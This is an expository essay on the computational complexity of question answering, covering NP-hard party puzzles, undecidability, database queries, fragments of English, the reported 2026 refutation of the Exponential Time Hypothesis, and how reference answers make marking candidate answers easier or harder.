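Questions about games seem to be harder still. Suppose the host and a rival take turns deciding who comes. The host decides about Ann, the rival about Ben, the host about Cara and the rival about Dev. The host wants every wish met, and the rival wants at least one to fail. The question is whether the host can get every wish met whatever the rival decides.

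She can win by leaving Ann out, which satisfies her father and her aunt. She then makes the opposite choice about Cara from the one the rival made about Ben. Exactly one of Ben and Cara comes, which satisfies her mother and her uncle. Inviting Ann solved the original puzzle, but it loses here because the rival can invite Ben and leave out Dev, and then her father's wish fails.

With any number of guests and wishes, this game is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and co-NP. A winning strategy needs a reply to everything the rival might do, and each extra move by the rival doubles the number of possible sequences. The strategy above happens to fit into two sentences, but if every winnable game had a proof that was short and quick to check, NP would equal PSPACE, which theorists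 also doubt.

Board games are similar when the board can be any size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether a player can force a win in chess on an n-by-n board takes exponential time. Ordinary chess has no complexity class because its board is fixed, and a single question has none for the same reason.

"How many" questions are also hard. To answer "How many guest lists would satisfy everyone?" the solver has to find the total, and finding one good list does not prove that the total is eight. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the entire polynomial hierarchy reduces to such counting problems. The hierarchy is a series of classes that begins with P, NP and co-NP, and its higher levels correspond to games with a fixed number of turns.

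Counting solutions can be hard even when deciding whether one exists is easy. An algorithm can quickly decide whether ten guests can each sit in a different one of ten chairs, with everyone in a chair they like. Counting the ways to seat them means computing the permanent of a table of zeros and ones, a sum that resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. Leslie Valiant proved in the 1970s that computing the permanent for such tables of any size is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

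The halting problem is undecidable, so it proves that unrestricted QA lies outside NP. The examples above don't prove this, since nobody has ruled out that NP equals PSPACE or even the larger class that contains chess.

Suppose a machine could correctly answer "Does this program ever halt when it is run on this input?" for every program and input. Someone could then write a program called Contrary that takes the text of a program and uses the machine to determine whether that program halts when run on its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When Contrary is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the machine answers. The machine's answer is wrong, so no such machine can exist.

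Every problem in NP has an algorithm, though perhaps a very slow one, because a computer can try every certificate of the permitted length. Unrestricted QA includes halting questions, which no algorithm can answer in every case, so it is NP-hard but not NP-complete. This conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

Halting questions can be short and look easy. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stop on finding some. The program halts if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Pierre de Fermat stated the theorem in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994.

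QA is NP-complete if it is limited to questions for which every yes answer has a short proof that is quick to check. This restriction puts it in NP, and the party puzzles make it NP-hard. But this version's NP-completeness is not evidence that answers are easier to check than to find. The restriction assumes that they are easy to check, and whether they are harder to find is the P versus NP question.

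### Questions put to a database

Theorists have exact results for narrower kinds of question. A conjunctive query asks whether a database contains items that meet several conditions joined by "and", such as "Is there a film that Agnès Varda directed and Sandrine Bonnaire acted in?" Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved in 1977 that answering conjunctive queries is NP-complete when the query is part of the input and can be any length.

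An example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) shows why. Fortnow imagines that someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. As a conjunctive query, this has 300 unknowns and 44,850 conditions, one for each pair of people. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 friendships, which a computer does almost instantly. But Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. A network of three billion users has more than 10²²⁰⁰ such groups.

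In 1982 Moshe Vardi separated the effect of the query from that of the data by asking how the work grows when the query stays the same and only the database gets larger. If a query has k unknowns and the database has n items, trying every combination takes about nᵏ steps, which is polynomial in n when k is fixed. Looking for three mutual friends among 1,000 people means testing at most about 166 million trios, and doubling the number of people multiplies that by about eight.

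Vardi's measure suits most database queries, because they have a few conditions while the databases have millions of entries. But the query has to be small as well as fixed, because a polynomial running time such as n³⁰⁰ is still impractical.

The gap is wider for queries that can use "not" and "every", such as "Which directors have worked with every actor on this list?" Answering these is PSPACE-complete when the query is part of the input, but still takes only polynomial time for any fixed query.

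### Fragments of English

Ian Pratt-Hartmann, a logician at Manchester, and his co-authors define fragments of English by listing the sentence patterns each one allows. For each fragment, they classify the computational difficulty of deciding whether a given set of sentences could all be true together.

This problem covers questions about what follows from a text. A conclusion follows exactly when the text and the denial of the conclusion can't both be true. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann, 2022) gives an example in which every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker, and John is a doctor but not a baker. It follows that John is a philosopher, because if he weren't, he would be a baker, which contradicts the text.

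The table combines results from that paper and from *Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025). The last example sentence is an added illustration.

| What the sentences can contain | Example | Deciding whether they could all be true |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns with "every", "some", "no" and "not" | Every artist is a beekeeper. | Easy: NLOGSPACE-complete, which is within P |
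| The same, plus verbs with objects | Every artist chases some beekeeper. | Easy: NLOGSPACE-complete |
| Nouns, plus "who is" | Every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter. | Polynomial time: P-complete |
| Nouns, plus "who is not" | Every artist who is not a musician is a writer. | NP-complete |
| Nouns and verbs, plus "non-" | Every non-artist chases some beekeeper. | EXPTIME-complete |
| The above, plus verbs inside "who" clauses | Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician. | EXPTIME-complete |
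| The above, plus pronouns that refer back | Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him. | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Anything that first-order logic can express | Every artist who lends a book to a beekeeper wants it back from him. | Undecidable: no algorithm |

EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that certificates can be exponentially long.

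Allowing "who is not" as well as "who is" lets sentences express "or". "Every host who is not an artist is a beekeeper" means that every host is an artist or a beekeeper. Adding a helper noun gives a choice of three. If every host who is not an artist is a plumber, and every plumber who is not a beekeeper is a carpenter, then every host is an artist, a beekeeper or a carpenter. Sentences like these can encode the party puzzle. With "who is" alone, the general sentences have the form "if this and this, then that", and an algorithm can draw one conclusion after another until nothing new follows.

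Verbs cause a different problem, because a sentence like "Every non-artist chases some beekeeper" can require further people to exist, each with a combination of trades, and thirty trades allow more than a billion combinations. The second row shows that verbs don't cause this problem without "non-". *Logics for the Relational Syllogistic* (2008), which studies these fragments, states the general pattern: "with inexpressiveness comes low computational complexity".

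The problems in the lower rows are hard whether or not P equals NP. Theorists have proved that no EXPTIME-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm and that no NEXPTIME-complete problem is in NP. So nouns, verbs, "who" clauses and pronouns are enough to put QA outside NP, even without questions about computer programs.

All of this describes the worst case. Madusanka and colleagues point out that most randomly generated sets of sentences are easy, because a few sentences about many nouns are almost always consistent and many sentences about a few nouns almost never are. The difficult instances of random 3-SAT have a little more than four clauses per variable. In the party example, that means a little more than four wishes per possible guest. Madusanka and colleagues looked for the corresponding difficult range in five fragments of English and drew their test questions from it.

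Short texts are manageable even in the hard fragments. Schlegel and colleagues generated thousands of sets of 15 to 30 sentences, tuned so that about half were consistent, and ran the automatic theorem prover Vampire on each one. Some of the sets came from an EXPTIME-complete fragment, but Vampire finished on all of them. Most comprehension tests use texts of about this length, so a fragment's place in the table is a poor guide to how hard their questions will be.

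### What changed in 2026

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Fortnow believes P and NP differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He notes that a proof might change little in practice. If P equals NP, the algorithm might be too slow to use, and if they differ, existing software may still solve most instances anyone cares about.

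In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. They showed that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, the quantity behind the seating question. The proofs don't settle how hard counting questions are, because an ordinary program can do more than add and multiply. Fortnow writes that theorists still don't know whether counting problems like this one have polynomial-time algorithms.

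In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which there is some constant c above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables. Each additional variable would then multiply the work by at least some fixed factor greater than 1, on average. ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms and leaves room for those that are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential.

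The evidence for ETH was that nobody had found such an algorithm. In August 2026, the record listed in *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* was still a randomised algorithm that takes about 1.307ⁿ steps. For a hundred guests that is roughly 400 billion steps, far fewer than 10³⁰, but each extra guest still adds 31%.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH. Its running time is a polynomial multiplied by 2 to a power that grows like n × log log n / √(log n). This power grows more slowly than n, so the average factor per guest falls towards 1 as the party gets larger. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), posted the next day, independently refutes ETH with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on 16 October. Both algorithms also count the solutions, and both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check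 every step. The algorithms also refute SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis that implies ETH.

The party puzzle is still NP-hard, because the reduction from 3-SAT to party questions involves only polynomial running times. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer every party question. NP-hardness alone never implied that a problem needs exponential time, though people often make that inference without noticing. For 3-SAT, the inference also required ETH, so it lost its support when ETH turned out to be false.

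Many results about other problems also assumed ETH. One showed that if ETH were true, the time needed to find k mutual friends among n people would have an exponent that grows in proportion to k, so trying every group would be close to the best possible method. Fortnow stresses that the failure of ETH doesn't make such conclusions false. Theorists now have to find other grounds for them, or faster algorithms that disprove them.

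The new algorithm doesn't speed up every problem in NP either. The best methods for the subset-sum problem still take about 2^(n/2) steps, and those for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ. Both problems reduce to 3-SAT, but the reduction creates too many extra variables for the new algorithm to help. If n cities became n² variables, for example, a running time slightly better than exponential in n² would still be far worse than 2ⁿ. The refutation also doesn't affect the EXPTIME-complete fragments of English or n-by-n chess, which provably need exponential time.

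OpenAI's algorithm also doesn't help anyone solve an actual puzzle. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of its two versions just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store an input that large. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the kind of 3-SAT solver that engineers already use.

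### Questions that need facts

Most questions in factual tests take little computation. A solver who fails on one, such as "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?", usually lacks information rather than computing time. Combining facts usually takes little computation too. "Which Nobel laureates in physics were born in Warsaw?" is a conjunctive query with two conditions, and any computer with the right database can answer it immediately. A system that gets it wrong has probably stored the wrong facts or failed to retrieve the right ones, so the NP-hardness of question answering in general doesn't explain the error.

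*Question Answering and Cognitive Automata with Background Intelligence* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2016) proposed a model that treats stored knowledge as a resource separate from time. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann wanted to compare Watson with the two human champions it beat at *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Their question-answering machine has a program that is the same for all questions, a knowledge base and a learning space. The knowledge base provides one string of data for each question length, prepared before any questions arrive. The learning space is memory that is kept between questions and erased at the end of the session. For questions of length n, the model measures the size of the stored string, b(n), the size of the learning space, l(n), and the time per question, f(n).

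The model of the human player reverses this arrangement. Her knowledge is built into a fixed set of mental states, and she can consult a background program when she needs to reason. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann proved that each model can reproduce the other's answers if it is large enough, but the sizes required differ greatly. A machine needs a learning space of only about log s to imitate a person with s states. A person needs roughly b(n) + 2^(l(n)) states to imitate a machine, because a fixed brain must have a separate state for each possible content of the learning space. Twenty bits of learning space require about a million states, and forty bits about a trillion.

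They conclude that, apart from speed, Watson's advantage seems to come entirely from storage. This conclusion depends on treating the brain as fixed circuitry, which is doubtful because the brain learns by changing its own connections. They suggest that a better model might allow for such changes. They also compare only which sequences of answers each player could produce, not whether the answers are correct, so the model doesn't put QA in a complexity class. It is useful here because it shows how far stored information and computing time can substitute for each other.

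In principle, stored information can let a machine answer questions that no algorithm can. One of van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's proofs uses a knowledge base that holds, for each length, the input up to that length on which a given program runs longest before halting. The machine runs the program on that input and counts the steps. If the program runs for more steps than that on any other input up to the same length, it will never halt. One stored string is therefore enough to decide, for each input up to that length, whether the program halts, although no algorithm could produce all the strings. For this reason, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann warn that unrestricted knowledge bases give their machines potentially "super-Turing power".

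A more realistic machine has a knowledge base of polynomial size and answers each question in polynomial time. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in the early 1980s that if such a machine could solve 3-SAT, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which few theorists expect. So even a very large store of facts would probably not make every party puzzle easy.

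## What a known answer contributes to checking

For open-ended questions in general, marking an answer without a reference is about as hard as producing one. A reference answer can remove most of that difficulty. In an appendix to their paper, Chandak and colleagues provide the tools to show this. They imagine an oracle, or perfect solver, for each of the four tasks: G* for generation, V* for reference-free verification, D* for discrimination and M* for matching. Q is again the question, A_Q the set of its correct answers, r the candidate and a the reference. Each oracle is a black box, so a user sees only what it returns.

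### What each oracle can replace

Someone with a perfect verifier can pass any multiple-choice test by submitting the options for each question one at a time. A question with four options takes at most three calls, because if the verifier rejects three, the fourth must be correct.

By contrast, giving D* a choice between r and an answer known to be wrong can't confirm that r is correct. D* returns r if r is correct, but it may also return r if r is wrong, because the list then contains no correct option and D* is defined only for lists that contain one.

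Generation and matching are together enough for verification if Q has only one correct answer, apart from differences of wording. The user calls G* to get a correct answer, then calls M* to compare r with it. For the smallest prime factor of 2021, G* might return "forty-three", and M* would accept 43. But if the question asks for any prime factor, G* might return 43, and M* would reject 47, which is also correct. Kim makes a similar point about trained models in *Rethinking Verifiability*. Training rewards a model for producing some correct solutions, so a solution it never produces may still be correct.

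Using a verifier to find the correct answer requires a search. If that answer is one particular string of n bits, each rejection by V* eliminates only one of the 2ⁿ possible strings. The search can take 2ⁿ − 1 calls to V*, and about half that on average.

More correct answers make the search shorter. Let S be the set of possible strings, and suppose the user draws from it uniformly at random until V* accepts. Each draw succeeds with probability p = |A_Q|/|S|. The expected number of draws, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the user always makes one draw and starts again with probability 1 − p. So E = 1/p = |S|/|A_Q|. In the party puzzle, eight of the sixteen guest lists work, so the user needs two draws on average. Chandak and colleagues define S as all strings of finite length, but nobody can draw uniformly from that infinite set, so the method also needs a limit on length.

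They compare generating an answer to hitting a dartboard, which gets easier as the board gets bigger, and verifying one to tracing the board's edge, which may still be hard. "Write a program that eventually stops" is an extreme case. A one-line program that prints "hello" is a correct answer, but verifying an arbitrary candidate means solving the halting problem. A large set of correct answers, A_Q, doesn't always make verification hard. Half of all whole numbers are correct answers to "Name an odd number", and the last digit is enough to check any candidate.

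### Asking about the beginning of an answer

The search for a single answer is much shorter with a different oracle, one that reports whether any correct answer begins with a given string of bits. To find 43, which is 101011 in binary, the user asks whether a correct answer begins with 1 (yes), then 11 (no, so it begins with 10), 101 (yes), 1011 (no), 10101 (yes) and 101011 (yes). Each reply settles one bit, so an n-bit answer takes n calls. The host who settled Ann's invitation before moving on to the other guests was using this method. Trevisan (2008), in *Notes for Lecture 5*, uses it to turn a yes-or-no solver for 3-SAT into one that finds a solution.

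The table compares the two searches when exactly one answer is correct.

| Type of answer | Possible answers | Calls to a verifier, at most | Calls to a prefix oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 999 | 10 |
| A date in a given millennium | about 365,000 | about 365,000 | 19 |
| A guest list chosen from 100 people | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰ | 100 |

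If there are few possible answers, verification can't be much easier than generation. Kim writes that without a reference, verifying the final answer to a competition mathematics problem is almost as hard as solving the problem, because a verifier needs the derivation more than the final answer. His example is the AIME, an American school competition. Another reason, given in the table, is that every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so anyone with a perfect verifier could solve any AIME problem in at most 999 calls to it.

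The prefix oracle's apparently large advantage over a verifier on long answers depends on restricting the verifier to one set of questions. A verifier for open-ended questions takes any question, including "Does some correct answer to Q begin with 101?" Given that question and the candidate "yes", it acts as a prefix oracle, so about n calls to it are enough to generate an n-bit answer.

Rephrasing the question also turns the other two oracles into verifiers. D* can take the question "Is r a correct answer to Q?" with the options "yes" and "no", one of which must be right, and G* can take the same question without options. So if questions can be about anything, generation, reference-free verification and discrimination are equally hard, up to a polynomial number of calls. The relations in the appendix, which make verification strictly harder than discrimination, hold only for oracles that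 can't take these rephrased questions.

Matching isn't in this group, because a matcher needs a reference answer to the rephrased question too. M* alone provides no information about which answers are correct.

### How much work the reference saves

If a is correct and all correct answers have the same meaning, then r matches a exactly when r is correct. V* and M* then always return the same result, so a verifier could serve as a matcher by ignoring the reference. Matching is therefore no harder than reference-free verification under these conditions. It may not be any easier, since some verification, such as checking that a number is odd, is already trivial.

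A known answer saves a lot of work when Q is hard and its answer is simple, because the matcher doesn't have to repeat the work of finding it. Chandak and colleagues note that matching may involve only converting units and comparing two values, or recognising a paraphrase. If a physics problem takes a page of calculation and the reference is 1.5 km, the matcher can accept "1,500 metres" without using any physics.

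### Unique answers and P versus NP

Chandak and colleagues also state that, assuming P ≠ NP, generating an answer is harder than verifying one when a question has a unique correct answer. They argue that a solver with only a verification oracle might need exponentially many calls.

That count applies to a solver that can only guess and check, while an actual solver can use the information in the question. The sum of two 100-bit numbers has about 2¹⁰¹ possible values, but ordinary addition finds the right one in about a hundred steps. Algorithms for 3-SAT also beat the count by using the structure of the formula, including one that runs in about 1.307ⁿ time. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow describes P versus NP as asking whether an algorithm can find a needle in a "mostly unstructured" haystack. A black-box verifier has no visible structure, so it is easy to count the calls a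 solver must make to it. Proving P ≠ NP is harder because the proof must also rule out fast algorithms that use a problem's structure.

A gap between generation and polynomial-time verification requires P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could answer every prefix question about a party puzzle, because a completed guest list is a certificate for a yes. Finding a good list would then take polynomial time too. P ≠ NP implies that some quickly checkable questions are hard to answer, but those questions might all have many answers or none, so P ≠ NP may not be enough to guarantee a gap when the answer is unique.

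Valiant and Vazirani (1986) showed in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* that knowing a party puzzle has exactly one good guest list does little to make that list easier to find. Suppose a fast program finds the list whenever there is exactly one, but behaves unpredictably otherwise. They proved that this program, combined with random choices, could solve every party puzzle quickly.

The method adds random conditions until only one good list is left. Each condition uses one coin toss per guest to decide who is in a group, then another toss to decide whether the number of guests who come from that group must be even or odd. The four-guest puzzle has eight good lists. Requiring an even number of Ann, Ben and Cara to come leaves three. Also requiring an even number of Ben and Cara to come leaves only the list with Ben and Cara and no one else.

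Trevisan gives a short proof that this works often enough. The proof assumes there are at least 2ᵏ but fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ good lists, and adds k + 2 conditions.

1. Any particular good list meets each condition with probability 1/2, so it meets all of them with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺².
2. If it does, any other good list still has only a 1/2ᵏ⁺² chance of meeting them all, because two different lists meet a random condition independently. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ others, so the chance that at least one of them survives is at most 1/2.
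3. Each good list is therefore the only survivor with probability at least 1/2ᵏ⁺³. Two lists can't both be the only survivor, so these probabilities add up, and 2ᵏ lists give a total of at least 1/8.

Nobody knows k in advance, so the method tries every value from 0 to the number of guests, running the program each time and checking any list it returns against the original wishes. No list can pass this check if the puzzle has no good list. If it has one, each round of trying every value succeeds with probability at least 1/8. Six rounds raise the chance of success above one half, and 35 raise it above 99%.

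Such an algorithm would put 3-SAT, and so all of NP, in RP, the class of decision problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by making random choices, never answering yes when the correct answer is no, and answering yes at least half the time when the correct answer is yes. So if NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time program can find every unique solution.

RP contains P and lies within NP, so NP ≠ RP implies P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved the converse, although it would follow if P = RP, as many theorists expect. In *NP Might Not Be As Easy As Detecting Unique Solutions*, Beigel, Buhrman and Fortnow explain part of the difficulty by constructing an imaginary world in which every program can call the same extra subroutine. In that world P and NP differ, yet a polynomial-time program can detect unique solutions. Most proofs in complexity theory stay valid when every program gets the same subroutine,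 so a proof that P ≠ NP implies NP ≠ RP would have to use less common techniques.

Chandak and colleagues' claim should therefore assume NP ≠ RP and cover only questions whose answers are quick to verify. Even then, it concerns the worst case, and some questions with unique answers are easy.

Factoring may provide a gap between finding and checking an answer without relying on this theorem. The prime factors of a number are unique and quick to multiply together, so finding them is harder than checking them if factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses the product of two 1,000-digit primes as an example. Cryptographers need problems with unique solutions that are hard to find, and Valiant and Vazirani say their theorem strengthens the belief that such problems exist.

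### Certificates and references

People who say that checking is easier than answering may mean that an NP certificate lets a checker test an answer nobody knew beforehand, or that a reference lets a checker compare an answer with a known one.

Multiplying 43 by 47 confirms the factors of 2021 without an answer key. But no calculation can confirm that 1422 is the correct answer to "In which year did the Teutonic Knights sign the Treaty of Melno?" Someone who knows a little history can reject 1922, and someone who couldn't have recalled the year may still recognise it, but both rely on knowledge they already have. Anyone without that knowledge has to look up the treaty, and the page that confirms the year would also have supplied it. With 1422 as a reference, a program with no information about the Teutonic Knights can mark every candidate by comparing four digits.

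Kim draws a related distinction between auxiliary and privileged information. People or programs can produce auxiliary information from the question and the candidate alone, for example by writing out the working or a critique. It adds nothing new about whether the candidate is correct, but can save a checker a lot of computation. Privileged information, such as a reference answer, is what the checker doesn't know how to produce. A certificate resembles auxiliary information, because it saves a search without adding any facts. A reference can save a search, as with a factoring problem, or provide a missing fact, as with the treaty.

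No answer key could have contained the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because nobody knew it, but the Lean proofs serve as certificates that let a computer confirm it. The listing for Anthropic's paper describes the text as primarily AI-generated and rates human understanding of it as "some parts", but the computer can check the proofs without anyone understanding the rest.

A certificate proves only the statement that the computer checks. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem. Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement for this kind of error and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound on the running time that still refutes the hypothesis. So a person still had to match the formal statement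 against a claim in ordinary language.

### Three conditions for easy matching

Matching is a reliable and cheap substitute for verification under three conditions.

The answer key has to be correct, because matching tests only whether a candidate answer agrees with it. The key also has to cover every acceptable answer. One entry is enough when all correct answers say the same thing. Otherwise the key needs an entry for each distinct answer, and the matcher accepts a candidate that matches any of them. Some lists are too long to complete. For Wei's example, "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps, but a player who isn't on it may still be a correct answer. In their experiments, Chandak and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only questions that their annotators judged to have a unique answer.

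Finally, testing whether an answer is equivalent to the reference must take little computation, as it usually does for names, dates and plain numbers. If the key gave "the smallest prime factor of 2021" instead of 43, it would be correct and would cover every acceptable answer, but a matcher would have to solve the original problem to mark an answer of 43.

Test makers can choose questions that meet these conditions. Chandak and colleagues cite two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and BrowseComp, whose creators asked for "single, indisputable, short answers that would not change over time". A single answer makes complete coverage possible, and a short one is usually easy to compare. An indisputable answer that doesn't change is more likely to be correct when someone writes the key and to remain correct years later.

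### Where references come from

When a checker uses a reference answer, somebody has already done the work of finding that answer. Wei calls this front-loading, and gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of test cases for a programming problem.

Preparing a reference answer in advance saves time when there are many candidate answers to check. Suppose an expert needs two hours to write a question and establish its answer, judging a candidate without a reference takes 20 minutes, and matching a candidate against the reference takes one minute. For a single candidate, preparing the reference takes far more time than it saves. By the seventh candidate, the reference saves time overall, with a total of 127 minutes instead of 140. For 10,000 candidates, which a training run can easily produce, the totals are about 170 hours with the reference and 3,300 hours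 without it.

Test makers can avoid much of the initial work by starting with the answer and building the question from it, as bAbI does with its simulation. The author of a party puzzle, for example, can start with a secret guest list. For any three guests, the list satisfies seven of the eight possible wishes, so the author can choose wishes only from those seven and know a solution without searching for one.

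BrowseComp applies this idea to facts on the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as 1,266 questions written by human "trainers" to be hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. A trainer starts with something specific, such as a person or a television series, and combines several facts about it into a question. Each fact might fit thousands of other things, but together they should fit only one. The trainers also confirmed that existing systems, including ChatGPT with and without browsing, couldn't find the answers. According to Wei, solving one of these questions often means visiting hundreds of websites, while checking a proposed answer often takes only a direct search to see whether it fits the description.

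Many BrowseComp answers therefore have something like a certificate as well as a reference, though this depends on how the question is built. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark with similar aims, has a verified set of 300 questions in two formats. In 140 of them, the solver has to find the one thing that meets several independent conditions, and a checker can test a candidate against each condition separately. In the other 160, the solver needs each fact to search for the next. A checker without a reference may have to follow much of the same chain, because the last condition can refer to something the question never names. With a reference, both formats are equally easy to mark.

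Building a question from its answer ensures that the reference answer is correct if the starting facts are right, but not that it is the only correct answer. A product of two primes has no other prime factors, but another television series might fit a trainer's description, and other guest lists might satisfy every wish. A program that only compares answers with the secret guest list would reject those other lists, so a program that checks each wish is a better marker for party puzzles.

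Neither method provides reference answers for questions that people ask because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together has no known answer to compare with the reply, and the reply rarely comes with a certificate.

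## When comparing with a known answer is itself hard

A matcher can use a reference answer only if it can work out what the candidate answer amounts to. The definition of matching doesn't limit how much work that takes, and someone can write a candidate that the matcher can evaluate only by solving an entire problem.

### A question hidden in an answer

Let P be any yes-or-no question. The following steps use a perfect matcher, M*, to answer it.

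1. Choose a question whose answer is certainly yes, such as "Is 43 a prime number?", and make "yes" the reference answer.
2. Write the candidate answer "Yes if P, otherwise no", with the text of P copied in. For a party puzzle, this becomes "Yes if the host can meet every wish on the following list, otherwise no", and then the list.
3. If the answer to P is yes, the candidate amounts to "yes" and agrees with the reference. If the answer to P is no, the candidate amounts to "no" and disagrees with it.
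4. M* therefore accepts the candidate exactly when the answer to P is yes.

Step 2 only copies text, so this is a polynomial-time reduction that calls M* once. Unrestricted matching is therefore at least as hard as answering yes-or-no questions. It is NP-hard because those questions include party puzzles, and undecidable because they include halting questions. It is also no harder than answering yes-or-no questions, because "Does r say the same as a, given Q?" is itself a yes-or-no question.

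M* needs a separate reference answer for each new question only if candidates state their answers outright. In this construction the single reference "yes" works for every P, so matching lacks the feature that seemed to distinguish it from generation, verification and discrimination.

In a smaller case, the reference is "43" and the candidate is "the smaller prime factor of 2021". The matcher has to do some arithmetic, but it doesn't have to search for a factor, because the reference is one. For a party puzzle, the reference "yes" doesn't help in this way because it doesn't include a guest list.

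One objection is that nobody should accept a conditional answer like this. Bulian and colleagues require a candidate to convey at least as much to the person asking as the reference does, and "yes if the host can meet every wish" conveys nothing to someone who can't solve the puzzle. A matcher following that rule could reject such answers without evaluating them, and the reduction would fail. But the matcher would then need a rule about how much work an answer may leave to the reader. Examiners could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether to accept "6² + 7" or "√1849" in place of 43.

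Test makers can avoid the problem by requiring a final answer in a fixed form, such as the single word "yes" or "no", or a whole number in digits. The matcher then compares a few characters, and whoever writes the answer has to do the evaluation. But a solver who finds the right answer and writes it in another form loses the mark. The method also requires a standard form that is short and easy to produce, which many kinds of answer don't have.

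### Formulas, programs and graphs

| Form of the two answers | Difficulty of deciding whether they agree |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers in digits | Trivial |
| Polynomials | Fast with random choices, but with no known deterministic polynomial-time method |
| Logical formulas | co-NP-complete |
| Expressions with sines and absolute values | Undecidable |
| Programs | Undecidable |
| Graphs | Between polynomial and exponential time, by the best known method |

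Multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms puts a polynomial in standard form. But (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x₁₀₀) expands to 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 10³⁰. A matcher can avoid the expansion by substituting the same random numbers for the variables in both answers and comparing the results. Evaluating the product above takes only 100 additions and 99 multiplications.

Suppose the reference is (x + y)² and a student writes x² + y². At x = 3 and y = 5 the values are 64 and 34, which proves that the expressions differ. They differ by 2xy, so the test misses the mistake if x or y is 0. If the matcher picks each number at random from 0 to 99, this happens for 199 of the 10,000 possible pairs, or 1.99% of the time. Three independent tests all miss the mistake about 8 times in a million.

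The Schwartz-Zippel lemma gives a general limit on the chance of error. Suppose two polynomials are different and their difference has degree d. If the matcher picks a value for each variable independently and uniformly from s numbers, the polynomials agree with probability at most d/s. In the example, d is 2 and s is 100, so the limit is 2%, almost exactly the true figure. If d is 100 and the matcher picks from a million numbers, the chance of an error in one test is at most 1 in 10,000.

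Random testing fails for logical formulas. If exactly one guest list out of 2¹⁰⁰ meets every wish, the wishes are not equivalent to "impossible", but a random list has almost no chance of showing it. Random testing does work for polynomials of low degree, because such a polynomial is either 0 everywhere or nonzero almost everywhere. Fortnow draws the same contrast on the blog Computational Complexity.

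The 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP gives a way to test polynomials without random choices, in less than exponential time but more than polynomial time. Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo showed in the early 2000s how to turn a strong enough lower bound for the permanent into such a test, and VP ≠ VNP supplies that bound. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October. One concerns testing noncommutative polynomials, in which xy and yx are different, but no title mentions a deterministic polynomial-time test for ordinary ones. A checker loses little without one, because it can make the randomised test as reliable as needed.

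Comparing expressions that contain other functions can be much harder. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether an expression is 0 for every x, if the expression can contain rational numbers, π, ln 2, addition, multiplication, exponentials, sines and absolute values. Comparing two expressions is the same problem, because they agree exactly when their difference is 0 for every x.

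The difficulty comes from equations in whole numbers. Gasarch (2026) recounts in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial with whole-number coefficients is 0 for some choice of whole numbers. Since sin(πx) is 0 only when x is whole, an expression can use it to test whether x is whole. For example, (x² − 9)² + sin²(πx) is 0 at x = 3, but (x² − 7)² + sin²(πx) is never 0, because √7 is not whole.

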